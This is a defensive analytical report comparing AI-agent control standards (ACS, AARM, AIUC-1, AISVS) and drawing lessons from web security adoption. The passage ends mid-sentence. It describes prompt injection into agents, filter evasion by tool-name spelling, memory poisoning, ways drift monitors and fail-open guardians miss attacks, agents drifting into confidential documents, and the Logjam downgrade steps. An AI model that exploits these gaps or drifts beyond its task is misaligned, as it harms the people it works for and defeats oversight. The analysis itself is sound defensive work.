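These results make a good case that origin data belongs among the strongest protections against prompt injection, but they do not show that a product with ACS-Provenance has that protection. The experiments tested complete systems that combined labels, isolated models and policies. CaMeL's figures therefore do not apply if a supplier only adds labels to an agent whose single model still reads everything and chooses every action. Even CaMeL does not stop a stranger's email from putting a false order into the summary that Priya receives, because the manager did ask the agent to send Priya a summary.

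### What the session record can prove

Prevention sometimes fails, and then the session record matters. Consider an agent that pays suppliers. It opens a session, asks to use a payment tool and receives a result. If the record holds only a description of each step, the chain of hashes looks like this:

h₁ = SHA-256("session started")

h₂ = SHA-256("payment tool requested, allowed" ‖ h₁)

h₃ = SHA-256("payment tool returned success" ‖ h₂)

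The record does not include the request, which contains the payment amount. If the agent had asked to pay 10,000 instead of 100, the text of all three entries would be the same, and so would h₁, h₂ and h₃. Adding the time of each step would not help, because the time does not depend on the amount. The chain can reveal that someone deleted or reordered a step, but it does not protect the amount.

The request fingerprint in ACS-Audit, here called r, fills this gap:

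r = SHA-256(full request)

h₂ = SHA-256("payment tool requested, allowed" ‖ r ‖ h₁)

A request for 10,000 has a different r from a request for 100, so h₂ and h₃ also differ. The software puts each request into a standard form before computing r, so reordering the request's fields does not change r.

The fingerprint is useful only if someone has kept the request, because nobody can recover the amount from a hash. Suppose an investigator finds a stored request for 100 and a bank statement showing 10,000. If the stored request does not hash to r, the request or the record has changed since the decision. If it does, the Guardian approved 100 and the error happened later, perhaps in the payment tool.

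Neither version of the chain establishes who wrote it. Someone who controls the whole record can replace it with a new one and recompute the hashes so that they are consistent. The host's copy of h₃ would expose the change, but if the host and the Guardian then produce different records, an outsider cannot use the checksum to settle the dispute, because both parties hold its key. If the deployment uses the signatures in ACS-Crypto, the host can show an auditor the Guardian's signature on the response containing h₃, although the Guardian could still have signed a false record.

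A record of a decision also doesn't show that the decision took effect. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, traces a stop instruction from the component that decides to stop an agent, through the channels that carry the instruction, to the points that must enforce it. The Guardian's "deny" is only the first step in that process. Any enforcement point may then apply the instruction, refuse it or fail.

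*Cedulon Decision Profile* (Dogru, 2026), another individual draft, proposes comparing signed decisions with an authenticated list of what actually happened. Each allowed action must match exactly one effect with the right content hash. For the supplier payments, the list could come from the bank. The comparison would reveal a payment of 10,000 with no matching decision, even if the request had never passed through the Guardian. No ACS profile requires this comparison, although it would reveal both altered amounts and unreported actions, two of the core's weaknesses.

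### Gaps that no profile closes

A complete set of profiles cannot make up for a bad policy. bar-capsule's example Guardian had a filter for destructive commands, but one extra letter in a deletion command got past it. The filter also failed to run when a toolkit spelled the tool's name in lowercase. These were mistakes in a teaching example, and bar-capsule corrected them, but the messages were valid under ACS in both cases. Switching on every profile would have given the operator a thorough record of the Guardian's wrong decisions without preventing them.

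Narrow credentials are missing from ACS's optional profiles as well as its core. evabenn describes agents that inherit service accounts and long-lived keys, so that one compromised agent can use every permission anyone has given it. The proposed remedy is a credential issued just before each call, limited to that call's purpose and valid for minutes. In June 2026, the document listed ACS's answer as "pending". Narrow credentials are one of the strongest protections because they limit the damage even when the Guardian has failed.

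| Threat | What the core gives | Profile that helps | What no profile closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden tool call** | The Guardian can block it before it runs | None needed | A policy that fails to forbid it |
| **Injected instruction to send data out** | Blocking by recipient or earlier steps, at the cost of blocking some real work | ACS-Provenance | Poor labels, or false content in a permitted message |
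| **Banned model or tool inside the agent** | Control over individual tool calls | ACS-Inspect; ACS-Inspect-Dynamic for changes during a session | A component the host does not report |
| **Harm that nobody notices** | A session record | ACS-Trace | A security team that ignores the reports |
| **Changed payment amount in the records** | Protection for the order and description of steps | ACS-Audit | A request that nobody kept |
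| **Dispute over who wrote a message** | A checksum with a shared key, under the June text | ACS-Crypto, if the deployment signs its messages | A stolen key or a dishonest signer |
| **Guardian that does not answer** | By default, the action proceeds and the host records it | None | An operator who leaves the default in place |
| **Action that avoids the hooks** | No protection | None | Tools that the agent can reach by another route |
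| **Credentials broader than the task** | The Guardian can refuse individual calls | None | Excess permissions that remain available when a check fails |

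## How other agent standards divide required from optional

Other agent standards differ from ACS in which protections they require. AARM, Errico's specification for products that police agents' actions, requires signed records but leaves narrow credentials optional. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, requires limits on the data an agent can reach.

### AARM Core and AARM Extended

Errico published AARM in February 2026. By May, the compliance software company Vanta had given it to the CSAI Foundation, part of the Cloud Security Alliance, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page lists Errico as one of four co-chairs.

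AARM has two levels. To reach AARM Core, a product must meet six requirements, all MUSTs:

- R1: intercept actions before they run and be able to block them;
- R2: keep track of the session, including earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read;
- R3: check each action against a fixed policy and against what the user asked for;
- R4: support five decisions, which are to allow, deny, modify, ask a person or defer;
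- R5: issue a tamper-evident receipt for every action;
- R6: tie each action to an identity.

AARM Extended adds three SHOULD requirements: measuring how far the agent has drifted from its task (R7), sending reports to security monitoring systems (R8), and narrowing the agent's credentials (R9). A product must satisfy all three to claim the Extended level, so at that level they work like MUSTs.

Core is stricter than ACS-Core in several ways. Errico's R1 forbids any "fail-open mode", in which actions go ahead without a policy check, so an ACS deployment that keeps the default setting, under which actions proceed when the Guardian does not respond, would fail R1. The paper is not entirely consistent on this point, because it also describes a product built into the agent's own software that can fail open or closed, and it recommends closed but does not require it. A supplier that offered both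 settings would break R1.

R2 also requires the product to treat data as belonging to the most sensitive class by default if nothing shows how sensitive it is. Suppose an agent reads an unlabeled spreadsheet and then tries to email someone outside the company. A rule against outside email after access to sensitive data would block the message, even if the spreadsheet held nothing sensitive. The operator can fix this by labeling the data.

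The receipts that R5 requires close a gap in ACS-Core's session record. In Errico's paper, each receipt contains the action's parameters, the decision, the policy behind it and the outcome, all covered by a digital signature that others can check offline. A receipt for a supplier payment would therefore show whether the agent asked to pay 100 or 10,000. The signature would not reveal whether the product had recorded false information, because the product signs its own receipts.

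| Protection | AARM | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocking before an action runs** | Core | Core |
| **Blocking when no decision arrives** | Core | Operator's choice; the action proceeds by default |
| **Check against the user's request** | Core | No requirement |
| **Request content in the record** | Core | ACS-Audit |
| **Digital signatures** | Core | ACS-Crypto, which requires support for them |
| **Reports to monitoring systems** | Extended | ACS-Trace |
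| **Narrow credentials** | Extended | No requirement or profile |
| **Inventory of the agent's components** | No requirement | ACS-Inspect |
| **Labels for the origin of data** | No requirement | ACS-Provenance |

Some evidence supports making interception compulsory. Chris Hughes, an AARM co-chair, cites research in which agents complied with policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% of the time with an outside monitor. R1 requires the same kind of check, though the monitor in that research was not an AARM product.

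### Narrow credentials and intent drift

The two protections that AARM leaves to R7 and R9 matter because they are its own answers to two of the threats it lists.

One threat is over-privileged credentials. Errico gives the example of a calendar assistant connected with full administrator rights over a company's Google Workspace. An injected instruction can then make the assistant access email and stored files. The paper's remedy is least privilege, giving each action only the permissions it needs. The paper lists this among the objectives that a compliant system "must ensure" and explains why other controls cannot replace it: "Even perfect contextual prevention fails if the agent's execution identity is too powerful."

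R9, the requirement for least privilege, is a SHOULD. To check it, a tester submits a request to read data and confirms that the credential issued for that request cannot write. A product at the Core level does not have to pass this test.

Errico's two texts also differ on what R9 requires. In the paper, a product should "support" narrow credentials, so the feature is mandatory to implement at the Extended level, but the operator can leave it off. Version 1.0 of the specification, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), uses "enforce", which makes the feature mandatory to use at that level.

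The other threat is intent drift, in which an agent strays from its task without an attacker's involvement. In Errico's example, a user asks for help preparing for a meeting with the Johnson account. The agent looks up the customer, searches related emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, follows that lead and opens confidential strategy documents. Every step has a plausible reason, but the user never asked for anything like the last one.

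R7 measures drift with a formula for semantic distance:

d = 1 − cos(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

Here r₀ is the user's original request and aₙ is the agent's latest action. A language model turns each into a list of numbers (embed), and the cosine (cos) measures how similar the two lists are. The distance is 0 for identical lists and near 1 for unrelated ones. In Errico's example, the distance between the request for a third-quarter sales summary and the agent's attempt to email customer data to an outside partner is 0.72. A product set to pause at 0.6 would hold that email for review.

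The measure may miss an attack that closely resembles the action the user wanted. For example, if an attacker's instruction sends the genuine sales summary to an outside address, the distance may stay low. Errico sets no universal threshold and expects each operator to find one by testing. The calculation can also add tens to hundreds of milliseconds to every action. These limits are decent reasons to keep the method out of Core.

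Core's R3 requires some check against the user's request but does not specify how to measure drift. A supplier could meet it with a few fixed rules, such as "no outside email after reading personal data", and those rules would not stop the agent in the Johnson example. Buyers may expect more, because even people close to AARM blur R3 and the optional R7. Resilient Cyber, for example, explains R3 by describing semantic distance, which is R7.

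The check also depends on what information the product receives. A gateway between an agent and its tools may never receive the user's original words unless the agent's software passes them on. The paper requires a product to keep the request only "when available". Version 1.0 is stricter, and Errico states there that a policy that ignores the agent's stated intent does not satisfy R3.

### Whether Core addresses all eleven threats

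AARM lists eleven classes of threat. According to AARM's website, a conformant implementation "addresses all of them", and Errico requires this in version 1.0. Products can conform at the Core level without R7, R8 or R9, so both statements apply to those products too.

Core provides real defenses against prompt injection, malicious tool output, data exfiltration and confused deputies (agents tricked into misusing their legitimate access). In each case, Errico relies mainly on three measures that Core requires: tracking the session, checking actions against policy and asking a person when the context is unclear. Core also supplies most of the defense against goal hijacking, in which an attacker replaces the agent's objective. Semantic distance is an additional control against that attack.

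Core offers only partial protection against over-privileged credentials. The product can refuse individual calls, and its receipts record the permissions attached to each identity. But the calendar assistant keeps its administrator rights, so one wrong policy decision can expose the company's email. For intent drift, Core requires a check but not the measurement that Errico says "addresses" the threat in version 1.0.

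The other four threats are harder still:

- memory poisoning, in which false information stored in one session influences later ones;
- cross-agent propagation, in which one compromised agent misleads another;
- side-channel leakage, such as sensitive data in error logs;
- environmental manipulation, such as altered files that the agent treats as true.

Errico's paper classes the last three of these as partially addressed and says that AARM does not fully prevent memory poisoning. It proposes controls including anomaly detection, output filtering, sandboxing and limits on trust between agents, but the nine requirements include none of them, so even an Extended product can conform without them. Version 2.0 is due to add requirements for coordination between agents, which may help with cross-agent propagation.

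So Core supports the statement only if "addresses" means "does something about". For seven of the eleven threats, either a Core product may lack part of the protection recommended in Errico's paper, or Errico concedes that the protection is incomplete. A buyer who reads only the website won't see these caveats. An apparently older description on AARM's GitHub page requires suppliers to satisfy all nine requirements to claim compliance, although it marks three of them as SHOULDs.

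### The argument for putting least privilege first

The clearest objection to AARM's priorities comes from Pierce (2026), a practitioner with experience of security and AI in US federal agencies. In *Observations on AARM v0.1*, Pierce argues that limits on access should be the primary defense, with checks on individual actions as an extra layer.

The argument rests on how companies manage employees. A database administrator can misunderstand a request, drift from a task or fall for a trick, much as an agent can. Companies restrict what the administrator's account can do, which limits the effects of any mistake, rather than comparing each command with the manager's instructions. By the same logic, a calendar assistant with only calendar permissions can't leak email, whatever an attacker persuades it to attempt.

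Pierce also doubts that judgments about intent belong in enforcement at all, because a language model may judge the same action differently from one time to the next. Pierce would use these judgments to study agents' behavior offline and turn the findings into fixed rules. One rule might deny any outside transfer within a set number of actions after the agent reads sensitive data.

Pierce concedes that there are hard cases, such as an agent that reads sensitive data and works fragments of it into an unrelated action five steps later. A fixed rule may not catch this, and narrow credentials don't prevent it when the task needs access to both the data and the outside world. Such cases are a good reason to keep R2 and R3 in Core, but not to leave R9 out.

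Two people replied to Pierce on the project's discussion page. Both discussed predictable enforcement, but neither explained why least privilege is only a recommendation. The paper doesn't explain it either, but the types of product it describes suggest a reason. A gateway can block a call without controlling who issues the agent's credentials. Errico notes that when an agent runs as another company's online service, the customer controls only the policy. A plain MUST could exclude products that can't narrow credentials.

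AARM could avoid that problem with a conditional MUST that requires least privilege of every product that issues credentials, and requires other products to report that they can't provide it. Buyers would then at least know which kind of product they had.

AARM is still little used. Its working group reviews claims of conformance, and AARM's *The system category for agentic runtime security* described five conformant products in June 2026. At about that time, AARM's *Builder Registry* listed 57 more entries as "aligned", a status that requires no testing. Those companies can truthfully say they appear in AARM's registry, which a hurried buyer could easily mistake for conformance.

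### AIUC-1: mandatory controls and tests by attack

AIUC-1 sets requirements for an agent and the organization that supplies it, not just for the software that controls the agent. An outside assessor decides whether the agent and the organization meet those requirements.

The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which combines certification with insurance for AI agents. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes harm has an incentive to make certification demanding. That incentive is weaker if other companies bear most of the losses, and AIUC also benefits when more suppliers think they can get certified. The tie to insurance is therefore promising, but it doesn't show that the requirements are strong enough.

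LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, grouped into data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and risks to society. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the standard was released in mid-2025 and that each requirement is either mandatory or optional.

The division in AIUC-1 varies by area. Aguardic, a company that sells tools in this field, explained in March 2026 that all seven requirements on data and privacy are mandatory. They include limits on the data an agent can access, protection of personal information and measures against leaks between customers. AIUC-1 therefore requires least privilege for access to data, while AARM leaves all of least privilege to R9. The AIUC-1 requirement may still be looser in practice, since limiting what an agent can read is less exacting than issuing a new credential for every action.

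Security has nine requirements, some mandatory and some optional, including attacks by outside testers, detection of hostile input and filtering of what reaches the agent. A certified agent may therefore lack some of the standard's security controls, so a buyer who cares about a particular one has to ask about it.

AIUC-1's main strength is its testing. Mindgard, which has an interest because it sells adversarial testing, reports that the security, safety and reliability areas require such testing, so suppliers cannot satisfy them with documents alone. Under one security control, B001, testers try to manipulate an agent into actions it should not take. Their methods include prompt injection, tampering with the agent's tools and multi-step attacks, according to Resilient Cyber.

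AARM's test for R1, by contrast, checks only that the blocking mechanism works. A tester configures a rule that forbids an action, submits that action and confirms that the product blocks it. A product could pass this test and then run with a policy that forbids almost nothing. An attack on the whole agent also tests the policy and everything else that might stop the harm, so it comes closer to the comparison that would expose compliance theater.

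Aguardic distinguishes AIUC-1 requirements that technical controls can enforce from others that are purely about having the right documents and processes. The standards body BSI performs part of the assessment, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Such an audit can show that a company has a plan for handling a leak, but not how often the agent leaks.

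Established organizations took up AIUC-1 during 2026. In July, the Cloud Security Alliance began letting certified suppliers display a mark in its public registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October, the AICPA, the American accountants' association, joined with AIUC to offer an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). In November, BlackLine described itself as the first company with a platform for "agentic financial operations" to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

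A supplier can still be the first in its line of business to earn the certificate, so it remains new to many buyers. Zeltser, a security executive who has followed such certifications for years, expects AIUC-1 to take several cycles to settle. During that time, auditors will compete, suppliers will learn what passes and buyers will ask better questions. Competition could lower the price of a certificate but also make the checks less rigorous.

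### AISVS: three levels of verification

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a checklist for testing AI applications. Each requirement begins with "Verify that" and has a level from 1 to 3.

*付録 C*, a Japanese translation of the standard's appendix on AI-assisted coding, spreads its rules for coding agents across three levels. At level 1, a tester verifies that agents cannot approve, merge, sign or deploy work they have generated. At level 2, the tester also checks that AI systems have narrow identities and permissions that stop them from promoting their own work from one environment to another, such as from testing to live use. At level 3, changes that AI makes to infrastructure and workflows must pass checks at least as strict as those for application code.

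Much like AARM, AISVS bans the harmful action at its lowest level and requires narrow permissions at the next. The two levels differ less than this suggests, because level 1 requires that agents "cannot" deploy their own work. Instructing the agent not to do so would not meet that requirement, so a supplier may have to remove some of the agent's permissions to pass even at level 1.

A buyer can easily use levels like these if the supplier states which one it has met. Without that level number, "verified against AISVS" could refer to a coding agent with or without narrow permissions.

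### Other ways to draw the line

AIAM-1 avoids the problem of missing options by having a single full profile. A buyer who knows that a product conforms knows everything the standard requires of it. But suppliers that can provide most of the protections but not all get no credit for the ones they provide, and some may decide not to try.

ACGP accommodates unfinished products differently, through a developer mode that it classes as non-conformant. Engineers can experiment with weaker settings, but nobody can truthfully present them as conforming. ACS could treat its own default the same way, by letting a deployment proceed without the Guardian's decision but not claim conformance while it does so. OSSASAI instead uses three assurance levels, so its claims have the same weakness as AISVS claims when a supplier leaves out the level.

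Microsoft's Agent Control Specification fails closed, meaning that an action does not run if the check cannot produce a decision. ACS has the same initials but lets the action run by default, so a buyer who confuses the two could wrongly expect an agent to stop.

Options can also become requirements inside a standard. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF. One Internet-Draft on compliance receipts has a profile, and anyone who claims that profile must fill in fields that are otherwise optional. A purchaser can then ask for the profile by name instead of listing every field in a contract.

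Making a field compulsory achieves little unless the standard also specifies what software must do with it. Agent Skills is a format for packaging instructions that agents can load. A 2026 analysis found that it has optional security fields but no rule for what a conforming runtime, the software that runs the agent, must do with them. If a skill uses such a field to declare that it should only read files, one runtime might block every attempt to write while another ignores the declaration, and both would conform. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, but the protocol at least defines how it works for those who choose it.

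| Standard | Minimum | Options | Who may use the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ACS** | ACS-Core | Six profiles and nine recommended hooks | Any deployment that meets the core |
| **AARM** | R1 to R6 | R7 to R9 | Products that meet R1 to R6; "aligned" companies appear in the registry without testing |
| **AIUC-1** | Mandatory requirements, including all seven on data and privacy | Optional requirements, including some on security | Suppliers that pass an outside assessment |
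| **AISVS and OSSASAI** | The lowest of three levels | Two higher levels | Systems that meet any level, so a claim needs the level beside the name |
| **AIAM-1** | The full profile | No smaller profile | Products that meet the full profile |
| **ACGP** | The conforming mode | A developer mode outside conformance | Products in the conforming mode only |

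## Whether optional protections get used: the record of web security

A standard with a small core depends on people adding the optional protections later. Internet engineers have relied on the same approach since the 1990s, and anyone can check the results on the web because many of a website's security settings are visible to every visitor. *Top 1 Million Analysis* (Helme, 2026) draws on a decade of daily scans of the million most popular sites. Some optional protections now cover most of those sites, while others remain almost unused even though they are free.

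### Mandatory to implement, optional to use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a rule about optional security. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, traces it to a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995. Attendees debated whether IETF standards should support "export-grade" encryption, a deliberately weak kind that governments allowed companies to sell abroad. They decided overwhelmingly in favor of the best security available, regardless of national policies.

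The resulting rule makes strong security mandatory to implement but not to use. Every conforming product must contain it, but whoever deploys the product may switch it off. Schiller accepts that switching it off can be reasonable, since security processing can slow a system down and may add little on a closed company network. A deployer who later needs the protection will still find it in the product.

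The right protection also depends on the application. In Schiller's example of a building's heating controls, the instruction to open a vent doesn't need to be secret, but an attacker must not be able to forge it. A Guardian's decisions are similar, because a forged "allow" usually does more harm than a real one that a stranger reads.

Designers often told the IETF that their protocol would run only in a protected environment. Schiller replies that nobody can predict where a protocol will run, and that protocols built for closed networks keep ending up on the open internet, by which time it is too late to add security.

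ACS is not an IETF standard, and its profiles don't meet this rule. A coding tool that implements only the core may have no code for digital signatures or for tracking where data came from. If its owner later connects it to customer records and wants those protections, the owner can't turn them on and has to switch to another product or wait for the supplier to add them.

### IPsec: a requirement that many products ignored

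IPsec protects individual network packets travelling between two machines, at a layer below the applications. The early standards for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, required every device to support IPsec.

Vendors sold many IPv6 devices without IPsec for years. A device without it could still exchange ordinary packets with every other device, so nothing broke and few customers complained. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Jankiewicz, 2011) lowered the requirement to a SHOULD. It notes that other methods, such as TLS (which protects web connections) and SSH (which protects remote logins), had become common and that no single method suited every case. A small sensor might lack the computing power for the full IPsec design, and a device with one simple function might need only a protection built for that function.

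Some engineers wanted to keep the MUST and exempt devices that could not meet it. Others answered that a requirement with exceptions for good reason is a SHOULD. They had a point about the terminology, but the two rules work differently in practice. Testers can check whether a device is exempt because its memory falls below a stated amount, whereas a SHOULD lets each vendor decide whether its own reason is good enough.

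Two machines need to share keys before IPsec can protect anything, but the earlier IPv6 rules only recommended a way to set them up automatically. An administrator can enter keys by hand, but Jankiewicz advises against it. So a vendor could comply with the old requirement by providing a feature that few customers could run on a large network.

### HTTPS: free certificates and pressure from browsers

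HTTPS stands out among the web's optional protections because it became widely used. It runs web traffic through TLS so that someone on the network between a visitor and a site cannot read or change the pages. The site needs a certificate, a signed statement that ties its name to its cryptographic key.

In August 2015, 62,043 of the sites in Helme's scan redirected visitors to HTTPS. The number rose to 528,498 by March 2020 and 658,038 by June 2026. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, an analysis of the same data by the company Helme founded, puts the latest figure at 80.3% of the sites that responded. In the *Security* chapter of its 2025 Web Almanac, HTTP Archive, a project that regularly crawls millions of sites, reports that 97.3% of home pages visited on mobile were served over HTTPS. The two percentages come from different samples and measure different things, since a site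 may offer HTTPS without redirecting everyone to it.

Most of the growth came between 2015 and 2020. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates to the public in December 2015, with software that could obtain and renew them automatically. Before that, site owners usually had to buy a certificate and remember to replace it. In the 2025 data, 52.6% of sites used a certificate from Let's Encrypt.

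Browsers also pushed sites to adopt HTTPS. From July 2018, Google's Chrome marked every page without it as "Not secure". The major browsers also began to try HTTPS first. HTTP Archive attributes part of the high adoption to this pressure. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of browser pressure from that of free certificates, because they overlapped, but they probably depended on each other. Warnings would have been unfair to small sites while certificates were expensive, and without warnings, site owners had no deadline for adopting the free ones.

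The number of Extended Validation certificates, by contrast, fell 51% to 4,186. These require a certificate authority to check the legal identity of the company behind a site. Report URI attributes the decline to the manual work of choosing, buying and renewing them. Another cause was that Chrome and Firefox removed the company's name from the address bar in 2019, after which few visitors could tell that a site had paid for the extra check. A supplier that adopts an optional agent profile will face the same problem if buyers cannot tell that it has done so.

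### Content Security Policy: widely present, often weak

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into another site's web page, for example by posting it as a comment, and visitors' browsers run it as if it came from the site. A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a list of rules, sent with a page, that specifies which scripts and other content the browser should accept. The browser blocks any injected script that the policy does not allow.

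How much a Content Security Policy protects a site depends on its settings. Many sites write some scripts directly into their pages, and the setting `unsafe-inline` lets those scripts run. It normally also lets a script injected by an attacker run, because that script is in the page too. A stricter policy uses a nonce, a random value that changes with every page load. The site attaches the nonce to its own scripts, and the browser blocks scripts without it.

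*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), by Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google, examined 26,011 distinct Content Security Policies (CSPs) from about 1.7 million hosts. Almost 95% of the policies that tried to restrict scripts failed to do so effectively, and more than 99% of the hosts with a CSP got no benefit from it against cross-site scripting. Even sites that avoided `unsafe-inline` were often exposed through their lists of trusted domains. Of the 15 domains most often trusted for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to get around the policy.

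Nine years later, more sites had a policy, but weak ones remained common. HTTP Archive found a CSP on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% in the previous edition. Among policies with rules for scripts, 92% contained `unsafe-inline`. That figure somewhat overstates the weakness, because about 20% of policies also used nonces, and browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` in some of those. Report URI found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8% of policies in June 2026, but it counted every CSP, including the many that have nothing to do with scripts, such as those that only upgrade links to HTTPS or stop other sites from displaying a page in a frame.

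The operators of all these sites can truthfully say they have a Content Security Policy. A survey that counted only how many sites have one would show rapid progress, since the number rose from 1,365 in August 2015 to 170,057 in June 2026.

Removing `unsafe-inline` is hard because the site's owner must know every script the site uses, including those from advertisers and other outside companies. A mistake can break the checkout page. Report URI says that keeping the setting is the rational choice for an owner who lacks that knowledge, and it recommends a mode in which the browser reports violations but doesn't block them. The company sells a service that collects those reports, but its explanation fits the numbers.

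A strict policy can be worth the effort. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026) describes Google's move to CSP, during which cross-site scripting fell from 30% of the company's payments for reported vulnerabilities in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. This measure is rough, because the share also falls when Google pays more for other bugs, and Google changed its programming tools in the same years. Still, a drop that large suggests the policy gave real protection. Unlike most site owners, Google also has engineers who can trace every script in its products.

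### DMARC: half of the records only monitor

Email lets a sender put almost any address in the "From" line. Two protections help a receiver check that address. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. A newer protection, DMARC, ties both to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner publish an instruction for messages that fail the check. The instruction can be "none" (deliver as usual and send the owner reports), "quarantine" (treat as suspicious) or "reject".

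DMARC's "none" setting lets a company use reports to find its legitimate senders before it asks receivers to block any mail. A large company may have forgotten that an outside firm sends its payslips, and a sudden switch to "reject" could make them disappear. But many owners never move on to a stricter setting. In June 2026, 398,597 of the sites that Report URI analyzed published a DMARC record, and 204,769 of those records (51.4%) were set only to monitor. At most 24% of all the sites analyzed therefore asked receivers to act against forged mail.

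Two rules show how much the wording of a requirement matters. In October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to publish a DMARC record within 90 days and to adopt a policy of "reject" within a year. Most of the domains covered by the order had that policy by the deadline. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use DMARC, but accepted a policy of "none".

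Google and Yahoo had great leverage over marketing companies, which depend on reaching their users. They used it to make senders publish records, but let senders decide whether to enforce them. This may have been a sensible first step, because requiring "reject" immediately could have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. But unlike the federal order, it set no deadline for moving to enforcement.

Agent controls have an equivalent of "none". To find the rules that would interrupt real work, a company may run its Guardian for a month in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This is good practice if someone has set a date for turning on enforcement, but otherwise the Guardian may never block anything.

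### PKCE: work that a library can do

OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", also lets an app act on a user's account without learning the password. The user approves the request in a browser, the browser hands the app a short-lived code, and the app exchanges that code for an access token. On a phone, a malicious app could sometimes intercept the code and exchange it first.

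PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, fixes this with one extra secret. The app invents a long random value v and sends only its hash with the original request:

c = SHA-256(v)

When the app exchanges the code, it also sends v. The server hashes v and compares the result with c. A thief who has only the code cannot produce v, because nobody can recover v from its hash.

The IETF published PKCE in 2015 as an OAuth extension, meant mainly for mobile apps. In January 2025, its OAuth security guidance required PKCE for apps that cannot keep a permanent secret, such as those on phones, and recommended it for other apps. The guidance also required servers to support it. Drafts of the next version, OAuth 2.1, require PKCE for nearly every app that uses authorization codes.

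PKCE was easier to require than a strict CSP. It works the same way in every app, so an OAuth library can add it once for thousands of developers. They don't have to list the scripts their sites load or identify the outside firms that send email for them. If the code is wrong, the login fails the first time someone tests it.

Even so, the option left a hole while some apps used PKCE and others did not. An attacker could delete c from a request, and a carelessly built server that accepted both kinds of request would then skip the check, as it did for apps without PKCE. The 2025 guidance closes this hole by telling servers to reject an exchange that contains v if the original request had no c.

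### How an attacker picks the weakest option

When two programs support several protections, they first exchange messages to agree on which to use. In a downgrade attack, an attacker who can alter those messages may steer the programs to the weakest option both accept. The strong option then protects neither side, although both programs support it and conform to the standard.

The export-grade encryption that the Danvers meeting opposed caused exactly this trouble twenty years later. TLS had included it as an option, and many servers still accepted it in 2015. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described the attack, known as Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It works in four steps:

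1. The browser offers only strong methods, and the attacker replaces the offer with a request for the export-grade one.
2. The server agrees and sends weak key material, with a valid signature.
3. The attacker changes the server's reply so that it names a strong method. The browser accepts it, because the signature covers the key material but not the name of the method.
4. The attacker breaks the weak key, reads the connection and forges the final message that should have exposed the tampering.

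About 8% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Their owners had seen no harm from leaving the old option on, and few browsers would have chosen it unless an attacker interfered.

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed most of the weak choices. An attacker cannot steer a connection to a method that neither side supports. HTTP Archive found only five combinations of encryption methods in its 2025 data and suggested that the short list in TLS 1.3 could be the reason.

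TLS 1.3 also protects the negotiation itself. The server signs a hash of all the messages so far, including the browser's offer and the server's choice. If an attacker has changed either, the two sides have seen different messages and the signature check fails.

An attacker could still try to push both sides back to an older version of TLS, where the signature covers less. A server that supports TLS 1.3 therefore puts a fixed eight-byte marker in its random number whenever it agrees to an older version. If a browser that offered 1.3 receives the marker, it ends the connection, because the marker shows that something interfered. In most of the older key exchange methods, the server's signature covers the random number, so the attacker cannot remove the marker. The oldest common method has no such signature, which was one more reason to stop using it.

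The makers of TLS software can also remove options through defaults. Erlang/OTP is a widely used programming platform, and its *Standards Compliance* page lists the marker among the features its TLS software supports. The platform's makers switched off TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by default for security reasons, but operators can turn them back on. A company with a very old machine can keep it working, while everyone else gets the safer setting without having to read about it.

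Websites need a further defense because an attacker can try to keep a visitor off HTTPS. If someone types a bank's name and the browser first tries an unprotected connection, the attacker can answer in the bank's place. A protection called HSTS lets the bank instruct the browser to use only HTTPS for a stated period, often a year. The browser stores this instruction, so the attacker can't make it use an unprotected connection to the bank during that period.

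As with CSP, many sites that use HSTS don't get its full protection. HSTS tells browsers to connect to a site only over HTTPS for a set period. Report URI counted 252,846 sites that send this instruction, but only 21% of them met the conditions for joining a list built into browsers, which protects even a visitor's first connection. HTTP Archive found that 4% of sites with HSTS set the period to zero, which turns the protection off.

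### Whether ACS protects its handshake

The handshake in ACS is a negotiation of this kind. Suppose an attacker who can alter messages between the host and the Guardian deletes `acs-provenance` from the host's list of profiles. The host will then appear unable to label the origin of data. The Guardian MAY refuse such a host but doesn't have to, so the session can go ahead without the labels.

The May draft of the *Agent Control Standard* let the host and the Guardian agree to use no signature method, even when the host started the Guardian as a local program and communicated with it through a direct channel. Another program on the same machine that gained access to the channel could then pose as the agent, and the standard's core required nothing that would prevent this.

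The June text's compulsory checksum is a large improvement if it covers the handshake and neither side will agree to drop it. But the text that reviewers examined for version 0.1.0 did not explain how the two sides should obtain the key or when they should replace it. The easiest option for an operator is to copy one secret to every agent. An attacker who takes over a single agent could then forge messages from all of them. IPsec had a similar weakness because it required a protection without requiring a way to manage its keys.

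The standard could borrow from TLS 1.3 and have each side compute a fingerprint of the whole negotiation:

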